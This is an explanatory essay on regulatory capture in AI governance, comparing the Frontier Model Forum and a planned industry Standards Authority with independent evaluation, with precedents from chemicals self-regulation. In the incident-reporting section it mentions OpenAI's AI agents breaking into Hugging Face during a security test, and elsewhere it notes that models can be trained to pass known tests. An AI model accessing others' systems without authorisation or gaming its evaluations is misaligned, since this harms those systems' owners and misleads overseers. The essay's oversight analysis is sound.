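# Regulatory capture in AI governance: industry-led bodies compared with independent evaluation

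## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea from the history of American railways, trucking and airlines, and commentators have since used it to explain the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Capture can happen without bribery. A captured agency may stop scrutinising firms closely, or it may write the rule that the biggest firms wanted.

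The idea of regulatory capture matters for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models and know far more about them than any government does. Someone has to decide what those companies must test and check that they did. The industry can do some of this through a body it founds and funds (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned one in 2026, a Standards Authority), or outside evaluators can do it. Critics expect the industry's own bodies to serve their founders. Others suspect that safety requirements mainly protect large developers from small ones. Both claims are empirical, but people test them far less often than they make them.

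### Why firms ask for regulation

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product with a supply and a demand, and argued that industries, as a rule, acquire it and shape it for their own benefit. Many mid-twentieth-century economists had seen regulation as a remedy for market failure, a view George Stigler thought naive. The state has a power to coerce that no private firm can match, and an industry can use that power to obtain four things: subsidies, control over who enters the market, rules that hinder substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Stigler expected firms to prefer entry barriers to subsidies because, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* (2016), newcomers would share a subsidy, whereas a barrier keeps them out. Exempting existing firms from a new requirement also favours them over newcomers.

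Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. He found that in the 1930s, American states set looser limits on the size and weight of trucks where farmers depended on them, and tighter limits where railway freight journeys were short and trucks competed most with trains. Railway influence could explain this pattern, but ordinary concern for safety could explain it about as well, because states with long freight journeys may also be thinly populated places where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. His second data set, on the licensing of occupations such as dentists and embalmers, gave results that he described as not robust.

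Later events also counted against the strong version of the theory. Within a decade the United States had begun to deregulate airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, and had passed new consumer and environmental laws over industry's objections. Sam Peltzman, who put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976, showed that a regulator seeking political support will normally give something to consumers as well as to the industry. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that Stigler opened up the political analysis of regulation without settling it, and that regulation is sometimes, though not always, worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

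The explanation of why politicians would supply such rules has lasted best. It draws on the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that small groups whose members each have much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little.

A hypothetical example shows how much more incentive a company can have to fight a rule than a citizen has to defend it. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $100 million a year and be worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people. The total benefit would be $1.5 billion, three times the total cost of $500 million. If a campaign to kill the rule cost $20 million, any one developer could pay for it alone and still come out $80 million ahead in the first year. A citizen who paid for an equal campaign to defend the rule would spend $20 million to protect $5. Four million people could fund that campaign by giving up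 their $5 each, but someone would have to find them, and each would do better to keep the money and let the others pay. Most would never hear of the rule, and reading it would take time worth more than $5 to them.

The example shows only who has a reason to spend heavily, and the developers may still lose. Charities pool small donations, journalists do the reading for everybody else, and other industries may have large stakes on the opposite side. Stigler himself wrote that not every large industry gets what it wants.

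### Rules that are too weak, and rules that keep rivals out

The example changes if a sixth company wants to enter the market but cannot afford the rule's cost of $100 million a year. Without that competitor, each of the five earns an extra $150 million, which leaves it with a net gain of $50 million from the rule. The five companies now have reason to lobby for a rule they previously had reason to fight.

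Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies of mostly American agencies, call this entry-barrier capture, the kind that worried Stigler and his predecessors. In recent decades, people have mostly worried about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement that are less strict and less costly to them than the law intended or than would serve the public interest. Regulators may leave their powers unused or manoeuvre over jurisdiction, as federal banking agencies did in the 1990s and early 2000s when they ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and thrifts they supervised. Corrosive capture may also be easier for an industry to organise, since every firm can agree on lower costs, while a barrier to entry sets some firms against others.

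Capture also comes in degrees. The original rule yields $1 billion a year after costs. If lobbying removes its most demanding test, so that it costs $300 million and delivers $600 million in benefits, the public loses $700 million a year but is still better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If lobbying reduces the rule to paperwork that costs $200 million and delivers $100 million, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced, and the capture is strong. Industry influence justifies abolishing a rule only when capture is strong, though opponents of regulation often treat any influence as reason enough. Even when capture is strong, a tougher replacement may be the better remedy if the problem is corrosion.

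### How influence travels

Money is the most familiar channel of influence. Firms contribute to campaigns, help with fund-raising and send business to politicians' law firms. They can also make threats. In models by Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, a regulator who wants to serve the public backs off for fear of retaliation.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of the channels of regulatory capture in AI, drawing on interviews with policy experts. One interviewee pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates according to their stance on technology regulation. The interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

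Information may matter more than money in a field where companies hold most of the information. A developer can withhold facts, as interviewees said OpenAI did when it published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. It can also release flattering examples or overwhelm an agency with comments. Agenda-setting works earlier, by determining which problems officials discuss and which measures of safety they use. Policymakers who spend a year on the diversity of faces in generated images, for example, have less time for police use of the same models.

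The "revolving door" is the movement of people between jobs in government and industry. A regulator who hopes for an industry job may favour the industry without being told to. Interviewees mentioned that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

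The hardest channel of capture to document is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials who admire industry executives and regularly meet them at conferences may come to see problems as the industry does without noticing the change. Carpenter and Moss think this channel is increasingly important, but they hold it to the same standard of proof as the others. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately tried to cause it.

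All of these channels can also run through intermediaries such as academics, journalists, auditors and standards bodies. Wei and colleagues conclude that private bodies with regulatory functions are open to capture in much the same way as government agencies. An auditor may depend on the firms it audits, and companies can send more and better-paid people to a standards committee than a charity can.

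### What would prove capture

Definitions vary, but on the reading of Wei and colleagues, who cite Dal Bó's 2006 review of the economic literature, scholars agree that capture requires industry influence on policy. Influence is only part of what needs proving. Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture:

1. a stated model of the public interest, definite enough that argument or evidence could defeat it;
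2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Much of the best-known evidence for regulatory capture does not show that it happened. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older the Commission grew, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured America's first national regulator. But the letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, not how the Commission later behaved.

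Inferring capture from who benefits is no more reliable. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and he presumed that they had come to value the cost as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but the rule could also have survived through inertia, because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because people liked it. Roger Noll, another economist, pointed out that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until Congress abolished it, the nearest thing to a textbook case of capture. Even in that case, there is no firm proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy.

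Company participation does not by itself prove capture. Suppose a developer tells a standards committee that a proposed test gives false alarms on a certain kind of model, and the committee rewrites the test. The developer had an interest in the outcome and got what it asked for, but if its complaint was accurate, the public also got a better test. Regulators need technical knowledge that mostly sits inside the companies, and a rule written without it may be unworkable. A company's support for a rule is also weak evidence of capture, because motives differ. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that firms could sincerely want to protect public safety. Another suggested that large companies want to turn their existing practice into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard. A company that would prefer no rule can also allege capture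 as a lobbying tactic.

A test this strict will sometimes miss real capture, partly because private conversations leave few records. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they consider over-diagnosis the more common mistake. Two further difficulties are specific to AI. First, people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 different goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly all of the interviews (15 of 17). Second, many of the institutions are too new to have a record that could show a shift, so the test cannot yet establish whether they have been captured, though their design can still be examined.

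### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (meetings, dinners, lobbying) in 13, influence over academia in 10 and the management of information in 9.

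Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Most feared weak rules or none, and one listed a retreat to industry self-regulation among the bad outcomes. Only three raised the possibility that companies might use rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One argued that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The other argued that developers had not yet commercialised their products and so were not trying to keep competitors out of a market, but that premise dates from early 2024 and is now outdated.

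The interviewees gave informed opinions, but they were a small group chosen partly through the researchers' own contacts, and none of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. A prompt list also makes people more likely to name what is on it. No rules for general-purpose AI were then in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so we can infer little about enforcement now from how rarely interviewees mentioned it. The interviews are good evidence of which channels people close to policy saw in use, but they cannot establish that any of those channels changed a policy for the worse.

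*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), published two years later, is a larger study with an angrier tone. The team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, through a literature review and ten months of weekly meetings among seven experts, and applied it to 100 news articles. Twenty-five were a random sample of articles the researchers had collected themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team counted 249 instances, 79 in the sample from its own collection and 170 in the Reuters reports, 11 of which contained none. The most frequent categories were attempts to shape public discussion and the evasion of existing law. The most common justification, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

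The figure of 249 depends on the researchers' judgement and on which articles they chose. Two researchers read each article independently before comparing notes. They had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels on which they could not agree. This is a respectable procedure, but it means the final number was negotiated, and trained readers do not easily agree on how to identify these mechanisms. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports, so the choice of articles also affected the results.

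Treating the instances as cases of capture has a deeper problem, because a company that breaks copyright law does not in itself change it. Birhane and colleagues reply that violations which recur without consequence risk creating a de facto law that puts companies beyond scrutiny. That is a fair worry, but supporting it requires evidence about enforcers, which a count of news reports does not supply. One entry on their list, "standard setting in consortia", covers the use of friendly consortia to set standards without other stakeholders. Anyone who applies that label to an industry-led body classes it as a mechanism of capture before reading any of its standards. Birhane and colleagues write that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its causes, so their count is not enough to support their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

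Both studies document how hard companies work to frame the debate, and the experts mostly expect weak rules to result. Neither study was designed to find out whether a particular oversight arrangement resists that effort.

### Setting a standard, checking against it, and five questions

A standard is a written specification of what a developer must do or test. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, and an audit checks the developer's conduct, records and claims against a standard. Take a hypothetical standard under which a developer must hold back any model that breaks into a practice computer network in more than 2 of 100 attempts. The drafters choose the network, the number of attempts and the threshold, and the evaluator runs the attempts. If the drafters chose a network that nothing could break into, even an honest evaluator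 would report a pass. Even a well-designed test doesn't show whether the model on sale meets the standard if the developer hands over a more cautious one for testing.

Whether oversight is industry-led or independent can be a badly formed question, because oversight can be both. An industry body may write a standard without doing any testing, and an independent laboratory may then test faithfully against that standard.

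Assessments are usually classified by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own system. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks it, such as a bank considering buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is an organisation that is neither the developer nor a customer. A third party may still depend on the developer's fees, or belong to a consortium that the developer helps to govern, so its independence has to be shown separately.

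Five questions help identify opportunities for capture, where a developer could steer its own oversight, whatever the overseer calls itself. The three requirements above are still needed to determine whether anyone has used those opportunities.

1. **Who writes the standard?** The drafters settle what counts as passing, and an assessor usually has to take their decision as given.
2. **Who pays and chooses the assessor?** An assessor whom the developer can replace next year has a reason to be lenient this year.
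3. **Who controls access?** Evaluators find only what they can reach, which may be a finished product through a public interface or may extend to internal models, records and staff.
4. **Who decides what to publish?** A citizen with $5 at stake will not investigate a developer but might read about a failed test, so publication is a cheap partial remedy for the imbalance that Olson described.
5. **Who can impose a penalty?** If nobody can, a developer that fails an assessment loses some reputation at most, and loses nothing if the failure stays private.

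## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Four of the largest AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now also want to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would do work that people usually expect of a regulator, including certifying auditors.

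### The Frontier Model Forum

In Google's *Frontier Model Forum* and matching statements, the four founders promised to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions for the industry. Anthropic's version listed four aims, none of which involves checking whether members keep their commitments: promoting safety research, identifying good practice, sharing knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and supporting the use of AI on large social problems.

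The Forum is a non-profit that relies on its members' staff for technical knowledge (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). Its founders also planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to guide its strategy and priorities (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*). Such advice does not normally bind the firms that receive it.

The Forum's members also help pay for independent research through its AI Safety Fund, including work on standard methods for third-party evaluation. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the fund at more than $10 million, from the founding companies and philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum recently released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting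 a model past its safeguards) and is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026.

These published aims don't give the Forum power to inspect members, fine them or publish findings against their wishes. Joining is easy because it requires so little, and by July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Since the Forum has little enforcement for anyone to weaken, the more realistic worry is that its existence makes stronger oversight seem less urgent.

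### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to establish a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would supply most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading researchers and pay for large amounts of computing. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

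Hassabis did not settle two points that matter for capture. He wanted a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he did not give their share of the seats or say who would appoint them. TechCentral described the board as majority-independent, a stronger commitment than his essay made. He also wrote that developers would share a model "up to 30 days" before release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a developer that shared its model three days before release would comply.

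The proposal won support quickly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposed technology regulation but preferred the proposal to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. The White House was also interested. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory body under the SEC.

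That plan stalled during the summer. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's Chinese summary of the same report for the financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against such a body.

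If these accounts are right, the lobbying that mattered most came from two companies outside the consortium, and it removed public supervision from the plan. That would meet part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since firms acted and policy changed. It does not show that the change harmed the public, and unnamed sources are weak evidence that the two men's opposition caused it.

The three developers went ahead without a federal partner. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Nearly everything known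 about the body's design comes from unnamed sources.

The Authority's status in December 2026 is uncertain. One news aggregator has described it as formally launched, but it is safer to treat the Authority as a plan until a company announcement or founding document supports that claim. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article from early December, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei called for oversight in September.

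The table applies the five questions to the Forum, to Hassabis's proposal and to the Authority as reporters described it in September.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The members, through the Forum | The new body, at first in consultation with developers | The Authority |
| Who pays and chooses the assessor? | The Forum does not assess its members | Industry pays most of the cost; the body tests, with help from outside auditors | Payment unclear; the Authority would certify auditors |
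| Who controls access? | Each developer | Each developer, until submission becomes compulsory | Unclear |
| Who decides what to publish? | The Forum, for its own work | Unclear for test results | Unclear |
| Who can impose a penalty? | Nobody | Nobody at first; later, failure would keep a model off the American market | Unclear |

### Testing, incident reports and old promises

According to 李, the Authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, decide how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. Its members could influence each of these functions without breaking any rule.

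The working group has not decided whether the Authority should itself test models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources for the growing range of tests that frontier models need, and would add further testing to what it does. Nobody has settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work. If both tested the same model and disagreed, the developer would cite the more favorable result, so one body's findings would need to take precedence.

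Members' knowledge of the tests also creates a risk of capture. Hassabis expects developers to help design the first evaluations. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, deliberately or not, which makes the score a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Hassabis recognises the problem and wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them from developers.

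Which incidents get reported depends on how the rules define an incident. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a security test. A rule covering "harm to customers" might leave that out because the agents were not serving a customer, while a rule covering any unauthorised access to someone else's system would include it. Members would also influence who receives the reports. Sharing them only among developers would help developers avoid each other's mistakes, and confidentiality may make engineers more candid, but legislators and customers would not learn how often incidents happen.

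At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Forum's members signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and companies have made other promises since. Most of these promises are too vague to check as written. Suppose three developers have each promised "adequate" testing by outsiders, and one allows ten days for it, another twenty and the third forty. If the Authority requires ten days, none of them has to change anything, but if it requires forty, two must delay their products. If the founders must decide unanimously, the developer that allows ten days can veto any longer requirement.

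Even the ten-day standard would have some value, because an outsider could establish that a developer had allowed only six days, whereas nobody can prove a breach of a requirement to allow "adequate" time. The danger is that the developers then present ten days as the industry's considered view of what safety requires, when it is only what the least demanding member was already doing.

### Who certifies the auditors

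The fourth function deserves the most attention because it affects the other three. Auditors would check whether a developer had run the tests properly, reported its incidents and kept its promises. An independent auditor can also point out a weak standard. If the developers also control who can be an auditor, they can exclude the people most likely to complain.

Suppose twenty organisations want certification as auditors, and the Authority sets three conditions. An auditor must employ people with five years' experience at a frontier developer, carry $50 million of insurance, and publish nothing without the client's consent. Each condition is defensible, since experience is a sign of competence, insurance protects clients, and confidentiality protects trade secrets. Together, though, they might exclude every university group and small non-profit, leaving only four large consultancies. Without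 any bribery, the developers being assessed would in effect have decided who counts as independent, and each could truthfully announce that a certified independent auditor had examined it.

Certification would also make auditors more dependent on their clients. An auditor that offends one developer normally risks losing one contract, but if it needs a certificate from a body that the largest developers founded, it could lose every contract by offending them. Legislators could unintentionally extend this effect by requiring certified audits and adopting the industry's existing list of certified auditors to save time.

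There is still a good case for someone to certify evaluators of AI systems, because customers, insurers and judges cannot easily tell which ones are competent. Developers also know better than most people what the work involves. The Authority could reduce the conflict of interest by handing certification to a separate organisation in which developers have no vote, and by publishing its reasons whenever it refuses an applicant. California has taken the job away from industry altogether. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes a new law, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

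Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs the AI safety non-profit LawZero, responded to Hassabis's proposal by asking for independent audits of whether companies meet the new body's standards, Kahn reports. If the same body certifies the auditors, its certification rules will limit how independent those audits can be.

The working group has discussed bringing in people from organisations that evaluate AI. 李 names two candidates for scientific adviser: Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. For chief executive, chair and other posts, the group has considered people from politics and business, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. According to The Information's sources,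 the group had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some people may no longer be under consideration.

Barnes or Christiano would bring rare experience, and either might resist a weak test. Both would also face questions about conflicts of interest. METR might want certification from the body Barnes was advising, and Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation ties him to one of the founders. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties might exclude most qualified people. It would be more practical to make advisers stand aside from decisions about their own organisations, and to specify who can dismiss them.

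### The founders' case

The companies have a serious argument, and most of it is in Hassabis's essay. He thinks developers are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and that their models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. A useful testing body therefore needs money to run large experiments and people who know the newest systems. Hassabis also wants it to revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, which a legislature could not do.

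A common standard could also require the same testing of every developer, so that none loses ground to the others by being careful. A company that spends an extra month on testing while its rivals do not loses a month of sales and may lose its lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. They disagreed mainly about who should have the authority.

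The strongest practical argument for an industry body is that the United States has no federal regulator for the job. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. A regulator might also be too close to the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to an agency under White House control. Because the White House is asking the developers to reach agreement first, the immediate alternative to an industry body may be no common standard.

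The founders have also supported a role for government. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* called for a lasting federal framework and a stronger CAISI. On 30 November Amodei went further and suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government authority to block the training or release of a model. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies also pointed to their own decisions to hold back models that had not met their safety standards.

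These statements are evidence against the suspicion that the Authority exists only to avoid regulation, but they do not rule it out. Asking Congress for a law carries little risk when Congress is unlikely to pass one. If Congress does act, its staff will look for existing standards to draft from, and the industry's may be the only detailed ones available. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may do little about the underlying problem.

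The argument from expertise also supports relying on developers only temporarily, because Hassabis himself expects the body to become skilled enough to write tests without them. Timetables for ending that reliance and for making the tests compulsory would make both changes easier to check. Bengio asked for a timetable for compulsory testing, saying that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise route out of it.

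### Where to draw the frontier, and who falls inside it

The Authority has to decide which models are "frontier" models before it can apply any standard. Legislators have generally defined them by the amount of computation used in training. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), European Union law sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold but below the American ones.

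Hassabis would use test scores instead, and 李 reports that the Authority would set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation. Scores measure a model's capabilities more directly, since a cheaply trained model can be dangerous and an expensive one can be mediocre. But a legislature has to amend a law to change its threshold, while the Authority could change its own at a meeting.

Suppose the founders' best models score between 80 and 90 on a benchmark and a rival's model scores 72. With a threshold of 70, the rival has to pay for testing and wait for approval. A threshold of 75 exempts the rival, and might also exempt one founder's smaller model that scores 74 and has never had a safety test. Either threshold could be right, but the founders have a commercial interest in both.

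Hassabis replies that the designation would be open to any organisation whose model met the benchmark, and that models below it, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. This answers much of the complaint that the scheme would crush small firms. It also separates his plan from the laws that Amodei wants, which Sacks has called "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs more easily than makers of small specialised models. The exemption does less for a company approaching the benchmark, which could come under standards that the founders had already written. 李 reports that the Authority is not expected to include Meta or most open-source developers in its first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them once their models are capable enough.

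Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, The Straits Times reports, disputes who should draft the rules, who should have a say in them and who benefits.

The question is hardest for developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. If a standard required every developer to be able to shut its model down within an hour, the founders could comply with some engineering, but an open-weight developer could not, because it cannot recall copies already on other people's machines.

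Such a rule would protect the founders' business, but it might still be justified. Open-weight models need more care before release because nobody can recall them and users can strip the safeguards from downloaded copies. To separate a safety reason from a commercial one, a reviewer can ask whether another requirement, such as longer testing before publication, would reduce the risk as much without excluding open models. Open-weight developers would probably press that question if they had a vote. Hassabis proposed board seats for open-source representatives, but it is unclear from accounts of the Authority whether the founders have kept them.

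Applying the standards abroad is harder still. Hassabis wants them to cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to submit their models. A legal condition for access to the American market would cover foreign firms that sell there, but the Authority could not impose one by itself. If Chinese open-weight models are not covered, the founders will bear costs that some of their strongest competitors avoid, contrary to the cartel charge.

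### The antitrust question

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate technical standards because they benefit buyers, but a safety purpose does not exempt a standards body from the law. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the national electrical code, which a private association writes. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects wiring in buildings, had recruited 230 new members to vote against approving plastic conduit, which they described as a fire hazard. The US Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust liability.

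Some of the Authority's work would carry little risk of this kind. A shared method for testing whether a model can write malicious software leaves each company free to compete on price and quality. But an agreement to release no new models for 60 days keeps products from customers, and competitors who jointly restrict supply are acting as cartels do, even if their motive is better. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called for a body that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, which could include such an agreement.

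The founders may reply that the government invited them to cooperate. Leading developers signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September, and the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #188*, interprets it as permission for the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards. That permission would make a federal prosecution less likely under the present administration. But the accord is not an Act of Congress and would not by itself stop a state attorney general or an excluded competitor from suing.

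A statute that put the body under a federal agency would give its members a stronger legal defence, so the founders may have lost some legal protection as well as their supervisor when the executive order stalled. They could lower the legal risk by publishing the standards, admitting rivals to the committees that write them, and letting each developer choose its own release dates. The last would have the biggest drawback, because a developer that delays a release could again fall behind one that does not.

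## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking

Other industries have policed themselves for decades, and their results suggest what a body like the planned Standards Authority would need to work. American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 with almost no penalties. The operators of nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors grade every plant in the country. Stockbrokers belong to FINRA, which can fine them and put them out of business. Hassabis's proposal is modelled on FINRA.

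### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In American polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A careful company could not repair its reputation alone, so the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care.

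The programme had ten principles and six codes, and the codes listed more than 100 management practices. They specified procedures but left the results to each company. The pollution code asked for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves every year, and no outsider had to check their answers. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

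King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

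The companies that joined the programme tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that method can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up. Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could point to real progress that it might have made without the programme.

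King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Without them, a heavy polluter could join to look respectable (adverse selection), then adopt the codes on paper and avoid the cost of acting on them (moral hazard). King and Lenox add that the association was protecting the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), produced a less favourable estimate. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Because dirty companies may be keener to join, the study predicted participation partly from whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since those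 companies had originally joined for other reasons. This method still assumes that early members did not differ from other companies in any other way that affected their pollution.

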